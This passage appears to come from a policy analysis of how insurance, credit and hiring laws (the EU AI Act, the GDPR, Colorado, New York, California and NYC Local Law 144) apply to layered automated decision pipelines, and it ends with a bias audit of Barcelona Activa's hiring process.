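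One presentation during the pilot nearly addressed the problem of layers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. According to the NAIC minutes, he also listed prompts, memory, tools and permissions as parts of a modern AI system. That list could help someone examining an AI agent, but it would not add Cigna's rule to an inventory of models.

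### Colorado, New York and the EU

Colorado's 2021 insurance statute, SB 21-169, covers algorithms as well as predictive models. It defines an algorithm as a computational or machine-learning process that informs human decisions in insurance, which is broad enough to include a matching rule. The statute applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and utilization management (deciding which care a plan will pay for).

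The statute is restricted in a different way, because it covers only outside consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and education, and the algorithms and models that use such data. Cigna's rule uses only codes from the claim, so the statute probably doesn't cover it. It might not cover a length-of-stay forecast based on medical records either. A price limit is easier to bring under the statute if the underlying price uses credit scores, because the limit then determines how those scores affect what people pay.

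Even then, the law forbids only unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. A limit that disadvantages big spenders would violate it only if the limit disproportionately burdened a protected group and went beyond what the insurance purpose justified.

Unlike most of the other regimes, Colorado's governance regulation requires insurers within its scope to keep a version-controlled inventory of the algorithms and models that use outside data, and to document the reasons for material changes. An examiner could use these records to work out which version of a rule an insurer applied to a particular customer. The regulation began with life insurers in 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

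New York focuses more on results. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, the Department of Financial Services explained how existing law applies to AI systems and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether using these systems or data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. The department suggests several metrics for the check, including the impact ratio.

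The letter does not cover claims, so it does not cover the matching rule or the forecast. Whether it covers the price limit is less clear. A fixed limit does not meet the letter's definition of AI, which requires performing "functions normally associated with human intelligence". But under the letter, insurers that use AI or outside data should show that their pricing guidelines are fair, and a guideline that turns a learned price into a bill arguably includes the limit. An insurer that ran the tests on final premiums would cover the limit either way.

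The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, published its opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include most claims software and car insurance pricing. Under the opinion, insurers should first assess a system's possible impact, then adapt their record-keeping, fairness measures and human oversight to that impact.

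EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes operations based on rules defined solely by people, as *AI Act AI system definition and insurance* explains. EIOPA's opinion on AI therefore doesn't cover the matching rule. For price limits, a 2023 EIOPA statement may be more useful than the opinion. It covers insurers that charge customers different premiums for reasons unrelated to risk or cost, whatever technology they use.

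### Who may refuse care

The rules on medical claims apply to the decision, whatever technology is used to make it, so they cover the matching rule more easily. For coverage from January 2024 onward, federal regulations require Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity by the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may write its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

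In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance applying these rules to forecasts. Plans may use software to help predict the length of a patient's stay, but they may not stop paying for care based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient's condition. naviHealth's reported targets predate these rules.

Under the new rules, a target could still influence which patients case managers refer to a physician. If the physician then decides properly, no refusal is based on the forecast alone.

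California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its rule is not AI. Such a tool may approve care, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It also may not base its determination solely on data about a group, and a forecast drawn from millions of other patients could fairly be described as group data. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

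#### Is a signature enough?

SB 1120 requires a licensed professional to make the determination by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Cigna's batch reviews took a reported average of 1.2 seconds, which is too short for anyone to do this. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

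An insurer has two ways to contest this. It could say that it refused the claim because the codes failed a billing requirement or the policy excluded the service, not because of medical necessity. Cigna would find that hard to argue for PxDx, because it has admitted in court that it uses the system to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. An insurer could instead argue that its doctors did consider each case, but quickly, because they already knew the list. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an examiner would need to know whether the doctor opened the file.

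Few insurers seem to offer that kind of proof unprompted. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that the most consistent answer he gets to governance questions is that a human is in the loop, and that he has seen little documentation. He would want an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. One example would be weak evidence of human oversight across 300,000 denials, but an insurer that could not find any would have trouble supporting its claim that a human is in the loop.

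### What general insurance law adds

Insurers argue that much of this new rule-writing is unnecessary. ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025), whose members make up most of the US industry, told a group of state legislators that robust technology-neutral law already applies "regardless of the tool used". They would rather lawmakers first identify a risk or harmful outcome that current law misses.

State laws generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Charging two drivers different prices for the same risk is a standard example of unfair discrimination. Maryland's regulator rejected Allstate's pricing plan without needing a definition of AI.

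The law on claims is also broader than the guidance on AI, because it applies however an insurer decides to refuse a claim. The NAIC's model act on unfair claims settlement, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids insurers from refusing to pay claims without a reasonable investigation. To violate the act, an insurer must have acted flagrantly or often enough to indicate a general business practice. This usually protects an insurer from punishment for an adjuster's single lapse, but when software applies the same rule to every claim, a lapse is easily repeated often enough to count.

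Enforcing it is harder. The model act gives patients no right to sue, so enforcement depends heavily on market-conduct examinations, in which regulators inspect samples of an insurer's files. The NAIC's handbook has long used a 7% error rate as a benchmark for claims. Suppose an insurer's rule denies 1,000 of 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and every other decision is correct. A random sample of all claims would have an error rate of about 1% and pass, but a sample of denials alone would have a rate of about 10% and fail. The examiner would also need a doctor to read the denied files, because checking them against the insurer's own list would find no errors.

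Allstate had to file its pricing plan, but health insurers generally do not have to file the lists behind their claims software. An examiner has the authority to request such a list but must first know it exists.

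## What AI laws and automated-decision laws cover

Suppose the invented bank opens a branch in the European Union and automatically refuses an applicant there for earning less than the minimum income, without running the learned model. The EU's AI Act regulates a technology, and it probably does not apply to this refusal because code that compares two numbers does not meet its definition of artificial intelligence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does apply, because it covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person.

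Most laws on automated decisions apply based on either the technology used or the decision being made. Laws based on technology can leave out the layer that caused the harm, whether that was a business rule, a learned model or a prompt. Laws based on the decision can cover even the simplest rule, but they often stop applying once a person takes part, so coverage depends heavily on what that person did.

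### When software counts as AI

Under the AI Act, an AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may keep learning after launch but does not have to. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "infers" mainly concerns how developers built the system. The system either learned from data or draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts encoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

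The Commission excludes software that only carries out fixed rules written by people, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month. The bank's minimum age and income are rules of this kind.

Larger sets of rules are harder to classify. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts expert systems as AI and gives the example of early programs for medical diagnosis, which combined many doctors' knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. But it also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" and excludes a chess program that searches ahead using hand-written ways of judging a position. A credit policy of 300 rules, in which one rule's conclusion feeds the next, looks a lot like the diagnosis programs, while a policy of four separate checks does not. A bank whose policy falls between these could defend classifying it as AI or as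 not AI.

Rules can also come from data. Suppose an analyst runs a statistical program on past loans, finds that people who moved house in the past six months default more often, and writes a rule that rejects them. The finished software contains one fixed instruction, but modelling produced it, and the Commission's exclusion covers systems with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of their life. An inspector could not classify the software from its code alone and would have to find out how the analyst arrived at the six-month rule.

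#### The argument about logistic regression

The most disputed passage in the guidelines matters a great deal to lenders, because it mentions logistic regression, the method behind many traditional credit scorecards. The method estimates the probability of default, *p*, as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is a characteristic of the applicant, such as the number of missed payments. Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past loans. If the sum in the brackets is −2, for example, the probability of default is about 12%. Once *a* and *b* are known, a spreadsheet can calculate the probability.

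The European Commission does not count systems as AI if they improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It accepts that these systems can infer, but considers them no more than basic data processing and treats many years of established use as a sign of this. A lender could therefore conclude that its 20-year-old scorecard is not AI.

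On a narrower reading, the passage excludes only software that speeds up other calculations. Its examples are a weather simulation and bandwidth allocation in a satellite network, neither of which involves assessing people. A scorecard fitted to loans that people have labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" is ordinary supervised learning, which the Commission includes elsewhere in the guidelines. The narrower reading also fits the rest of the Act better, since the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and much credit scoring uses this formula. But the passage is worded poorly enough that a careful lawyer could argue that such scorecards are excluded.

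Oddly, if one bank uses logistic regression and another uses a more complex model that is equally accurate on the same applicants, the first might have no obligations to those applicants under the AI Act.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

The European Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system to face no duties under the Act. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score.

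The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain many examples but are not final. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The table gives the draft's position on some uses in credit and insurance.

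| Use of an AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Credit is an essential service |
| Credit agency's score that another company uses to decide on housing or a phone contract | Yes | The system's user and the decision-maker can be different companies |
| Separate model that only sets the price of a loan | No | The list does not include loan pricing alone |
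| One system that both scores and prices | Yes | It includes a creditworthiness assessment |
| Detection of forged payslips | No | The Act has an exception for financial fraud |
| Assistant that helps people complete a loan application | No | It takes no part in the formal assessment |
| Score used solely for travel loans or premium credit cards | No | These are not essential services |
| Handling of health insurance claims | No | Claims are separate from assessing and pricing risk |

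The fraud exception could be broad, because it applies even if the lender later uses the fraud system's output in the credit assessment. A detector that mistakes payslips with unusual layouts for forgeries could therefore block the same applicants as a bad credit score, without the duties that apply to credit scoring. Because claims are excluded, neither a forecast of nursing home stays nor a rule like Cigna's would be high-risk on this ground.

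#### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an AI system from the high-risk category, even in a listed area, if it does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
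4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation, as credit scoring does. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system, and they can penalize a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

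The payslip reader would probably be high-risk under the draft, in which a component loses its exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. The reader's income figure goes into two knockout rules and a score with no person in between. On its own, the reader would seem to qualify easily for exemption, because the Act's explanatory text describes turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task.

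The draft's examples on public benefits suggest how a bank could change that. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler if the handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. If an underwriter had to compare every extracted figure with the payslip, the bank would have a much better case for exemption. That check would also have caught the blank field that became an income of zero.

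The same principle covers agents that work through linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The draft would treat the combination as one system, to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless. This is the closest the AI Act's rules come to recognising a hybrid pipeline, but the passage is about combining several AI systems, not combining an AI system with business rules and people.

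### Whether the rules around a model belong to the system

Under the draft, a system's boundaries are assessed case by case, based on its components, purpose and links with other systems. Three ways of organising the same loan decision show how much where those boundaries fall could depend on software design.

In one arrangement, a vendor sells a package that calculates a score, compares it with a cut-off of 500 and returns "approve" or "decline". The cut-off is part of the product, so the vendor has to consider it in testing. In another, the vendor's product returns only the score, and the bank's own rules software applies the cut-off. The cut-off is now arguably outside the AI system, although every applicant gets the same result as in the first arrangement. In a third, a knockout rule rejects people before the vendor's product runs. No AI output contributes to those refusals, so the rule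 is almost certainly outside the AI system, even if it runs on the same server.

An authority could argue that the principle against splitting systems brings the bank's cut-off back into scope. That would be reasonable, since a score has no effect on an approval until somebody compares it with the cut-off, but the same argument would be weak for the knockout rule.

Some duties still extend to the layers around a model. The amended text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to assess risks from foreseeable misuse, which it defines to include uses that result from "interaction with other systems". A vendor whose scoring model accepts only numbers could foresee that some bank will replace blanks with zeros. The vendor has to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or adequate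 technical information, but it could easily warn banks that zero means "no income" and never "unknown".

The bank has a matching duty, because a deployer that controls a high-risk system's input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Recording unread payslips as zeros would be hard to defend under that duty.

Deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the impact on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, the groups likely to be affected, the risks to those groups, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. A bank would have to mention its knockout rules to describe that process honestly, but nothing in the list requires it to test them. The Commission published a draft template in November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter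 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that feedback is open until January 15, 2027.

### Who becomes responsible after a change

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. Providers have the heavier duties, including risk management, testing and documentation. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both. A bank that buys one is normally only a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

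A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the answers in this table are inferences from the definitions.

| What the bank does | Does it become the provider? | Why |
|---|---|---|
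| Lowers the soft cut-off of a bought system from 660 to 640, within the range the vendor tested | Probably not | The vendor foresaw the change |
| Chooses a cut-off far outside that range | Possibly | The change may affect accuracy or bias in ways nobody assessed |
| Deletes an instruction against bias from a bought underwriting tool's prompt | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it | The deletion may affect compliance |
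| Writes a prompt that makes a general chatbot assess loans, although the vendor clearly excluded such uses | Yes | The new purpose is high-risk |
| Uses a bought high-risk system under its own brand | Yes, though a contract can allocate the duties differently | The bank has put its name on the system |

The size of an edit has little to do with whether it makes a bank legally responsible for the whole tool. Deleting a single sentence against bias, like the one Bowen and colleagues tested, could be enough, and a credit manager who makes that edit is unlikely to know this.

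Vendors can also influence whether a customer's change counts as a substantial modification. If a vendor's assessment allows for almost any prompt and cut-off, few changes will count. That is good for everyone if the vendor tested a sensible range of settings. If the vendor only listed them, changes could go untested while each company assumes the other is responsible.

Whether a general chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on how the vendor describes it. Under the draft, a vendor that presents its product as suitable for nearly everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has itself supplied a high-risk system. Forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes that use.

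#### Duties on models and duties on systems

Another part of the Act covers the language model inside the payslip reader. The EU regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and systems by the risks of their use, as the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

The model's developer must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't include checking how a particular bank's prompt defines "income", so a developer could fulfil them all while the bank's payslip reader confuses gross pay with take-home pay.

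A bank that edits a prompt does not become the provider of the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt involves no training. The bank's responsibility for the prompt therefore has to come from the rules on AI systems, which are not yet in force for credit scoring.

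### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from these dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The original date was August 2, 2026.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

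The definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. According to Uuk, the Commission was using its powers over these models in November 2026 to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At that point, the duties on credit scores would not apply for another year.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards meant to help providers comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament Research Service, they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

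The delay may last much longer for existing systems. According to the Commission's draft, a high-risk system that a financial institution puts into service before the rules apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a bank launches a score in November 2027. Replacing the model in 2029 would probably count as a significant change, but adding a knockout rule or changing the cut-off would less clearly count. The bank would therefore have a reason to keep an ageing model and adjust the layers around it, where the Act is weakest.

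### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The software does not have to learn or infer anything, so a minimum-income rule and a learned score both fall under the article.

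Lenders may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, national law allows it or the applicant explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the lender must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so these rights do not depend on the Omnibus.

#### When a score is already the decision

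SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells credit scores to lenders. A lender received an applicant's score and refused them a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that the lender had made the decision and SCHUFA had only helped prepare it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it because it had not refused the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain it because it had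 not calculated it.

The judgment matters for pipelines because it allows an early layer to count as the decision. However, the Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, the judgment very likely applies. If it refuses 60, it could plausibly argue that something else determines the outcome. The case also involved two companies, and the concern about a gap in protection is weaker within a single bank. Even there, a refusal would still be solely automated if the underwriter simply confirmed whatever the software recommended.

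The invented applicant with a score of 648 would probably not benefit, because the underwriter refused the loan over the temporary job, which the score did not include. Someone with a score of 480, whom the software rejected outright, would have a much stronger claim to human intervention.

#### What the applicant can find out

A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned the explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, but a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

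A European applicant could ask for the personal data that the bank used and for an explanation of how a different income would have affected the score. The data would include the income of zero that resulted from the unread payslip, so the request could expose this kind of faulty handoff.

The Court did not require companies to publish their trade secrets. If a company objects to disclosure, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The applicant still has to request the information. Article 22 and the right to an explanation help one person at a time, so a bank could answer every request properly without comparing how its knockout rules affect different groups.

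### How much must a person do?

If a law covers only decisions made without human involvement, a firm can try to avoid it by adding a human. Legislators have responded by specifying what that person has to contribute.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also lets companies automate significant decisions more freely than before, except those based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Signing a refusal without opening the file would not be meaningful involvement under any natural reading, but the term leaves unclear how much more a reviewer must do.

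California is more specific. Its privacy agency's rules cover technology that uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those on lending, housing and jobs, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and usually offer a way to opt out. The rules exclude calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, so a spreadsheet that rejects applicants by itself is covered. Many loan decisions are not covered, because the underlying privacy statute exempts financial data subject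 to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado has moved from regulating AI systems towards regulating automated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act covered high-risk AI systems, but before it took effect, legislators replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence" and drops the requirement to conduct impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

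Colorado's narrower AI statute retains duties on transparency and documentation, along with rights for consumers. They apply if technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The state's attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

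Adding a human reviewer is less likely to take a system outside a law that tests for material influence, because software can influence even a careful reviewer. The table compares how the tests would probably apply to a credit score that an underwriter sees before deciding. It omits exemptions, such as California's for financial data.

| Law | Test | Underwriter studies every file | Underwriter accepts every recommendation |
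|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Is credit scoring the system's purpose? | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR | Is the decision solely automated, or does it draw strongly on a score? | Usually not covered | Covered |
| UK law | Is human involvement meaningful? | Not covered | Covered |
| California rules | Does the reviewer understand, analyse and have authority? | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Does the technology materially influence the decision? | Covered if the score mattered | Covered |

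The AI Act is the strictest of these laws on whether human involvement exempts a system. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed purpose makes a system high-risk. The Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

In the UK and California, a lender can fall outside the rules on automated decisions by hiring competent underwriters and giving them time to review applications. This is partly intended, since real review is one of the protections these laws are meant to secure. But a good underwriter cannot help an applicant if a knockout rule rejects the application before the underwriter sees it. A regulator would have to apply the test for human review at each point where an application can leave the pipeline, instead of accepting that the lender "has human review".

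### How employers could stay outside Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. It leaves each employer to decide how much its software counts in a decision. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

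Whether the law covers a tool depends on both how it was built and how it is used. The tool must come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so a hand-written rule that rejects anyone without a driving licence probably isn't covered. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

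Suppose an employer adds up three marks out of 100 for each candidate, weighting the software's mark at 30%, an interview at 35% and a test that staff grade by hand at 35%. The software's mark has less weight than either of the others, so the employer can conclude that the law does not apply.

Weight is a poor measure of influence, however. Suppose interviewers give nearly everyone a similar mark, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test marks vary just as little. The software's marks have a standard deviation of 20. If the three marks are unrelated, the software's share of the variation in the total is:

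(0.30 × 20)² / [(0.30 × 20)² + 2 × (0.35 × 5)²] = 36 / 42.1 = 85%

The criterion with the smallest weight therefore accounts for most of the differences between candidates, and an employer applying the city's definition in good faith could fail to notice this. The definition is even harder to apply when managers have no fixed weights and consider the software's output along with everything else.

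As far as outsiders can see, compliance has been low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3% of the employers. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit or notice. An employer that posts no audit may use no automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to cover it, or may be breaking the law, and a job applicant cannot tell which.

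The figures show that the public cannot use the law to find out which employers are complying, which is a serious weakness in a law based on publishing information. They do not prove that 95% of employers broke the law.

Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls.

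Complaints were always likely to be rare because a rejected candidate who received no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved. Even a candidate who did suspect it could not see how much weight the employer gave the output. An inspector who wanted to check would need past candidates' marks and the final decisions, and could then easily do the calculation above.

### Should a definition be narrow or broad?

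Critics sometimes underrate the case for a narrow definition of AI. Many of the AI Act's duties make sense only for systems that learn or infer. A minimum-age rule, for example, has no training data to examine and gives the same answer every time. Anyone can understand it and ask whether it is lawful, while finding a learned model's faults may take months of testing. If every fixed rule counted as AI, a small lender could have to prepare a compliance file for its spreadsheets, and authorities would have less time for systems that are hard to understand.

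Older laws still apply. In the EU, a rule that refuses people because of their ethnicity is illegal whether or not it is AI. Broad laws can also be hard to sustain politically. After Colorado replaced its 2024 act, Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News that the earlier attempt was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

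The best argument against a narrow definition is that firms choose which layer makes the decision. A bank can replace a learned model with the 20 most useful rules the model discovered, or move a cut-off from a vendor's product into its own software. It may have good reasons for either change, such as simplicity, and applicants may get much the same results, but its legal duties could change completely. A readable rule is also of little use if nobody reads it. Earnest's rule refusing applicants without a green card was easy to read and ran for years.

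Laws that apply to automated decisions avoid disputes over whether a system counts as AI, but they raise disputes over how much a person was involved in the decision. They also create a lot of paperwork if they cover trivial decisions, so the GDPR and California's rules cover only significant ones. For lending in the EU, having both AI laws and automated-decision laws removes much of the danger in a narrow definition of AI, because someone refused by a fixed rule can still demand a human review under Article 22 of the GDPR.

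Human review of individual decisions does little about patterns of bias across applicants. Suppose the rule against people who recently moved house rejects 5% of one ethnic group and 20% of another. The acceptance rates are then 95% and 80%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If the rule is not AI, the AI Act does not require the bank to examine it for bias. Even if every rejected applicant asked for a human review, the reviewer could correctly confirm each time that the applicant had moved house, without noticing the disparity between the groups.

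## What model evaluations and bias audits test

A bias audit of the bank's final decisions could reveal the disparity caused by the rule against people who recently moved house. An audit of its learned model would not, because the rule rejects those applicants before the model scores them. Both are called audits. Tests of language models are similarly ambiguous, because the model may have been tested with very different prompts and tools from the ones its users get.

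### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a platform from an outside vendor. Galdón-Clavell audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times.

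| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A documented check for unfair requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns it to an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. TalentClue searches the profiles | Vendor's software | The matching logic, and a record of the filters used |
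| 5. TalentClue returns a list | Vendor's software | A record of who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on what happened next |

TalentClue's filters include sex and age, so an analyst could have excluded all women or everyone over 50 from a search, much as a knockout rule would. The audit could not have detected this.

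Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates varied much more by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
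| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the low-paid and part-time jobs and worse in the others. The ratio was also low, at 0.77, for women aged 46 to 55 compared with men of the same age. The average minimum salary of the vacancies matched to women was €1,147 lower than for men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors.

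The audited data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Employers or analysts may have excluded them, they may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data before the audit.

#### Weak points in the data

The dataset has no information on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so it cannot show whether the men and women being compared were equally suitable. Education levels may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted people with degrees and other higher qualifications about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women held most of the degrees, so rejecting overqualified people would hurt women more, even if no analyst paid attention to sex.

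The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is also very close to the usual warning threshold of 0.80. It would have reached 0.80 if analysts had shortlisted 13 more women for every 10,000 records. The reported significance test shows that the two rates probably differ, but it does not show that the true ratio is below 0.80. Gender is missing from 24% of records, which could move the result in either direction. The salary figures also leave out many records. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the rate for men outside those bands must have been above 11.89%.

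Some groups are too small for firm conclusions. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, but it is based on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlisting. Galdón-Clavell describes this result and the low rates for candidates from other countries as indicative. A few of the published counts are also inconsistent. For example, the paper gives a group size of 242 for non-EU candidates and reports that 0.077% of them reached employers, which would be less than one person.

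Combining five years of data hides a large change. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming the two groups were the same size, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The fall in the overall rate would have halved the gap by itself, but the gap shrank by much more than that. An auditor would have reported a serious problem from the 2017 data alone but no warning sign from the 2022 data alone.

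#### What an audit of the software would have found

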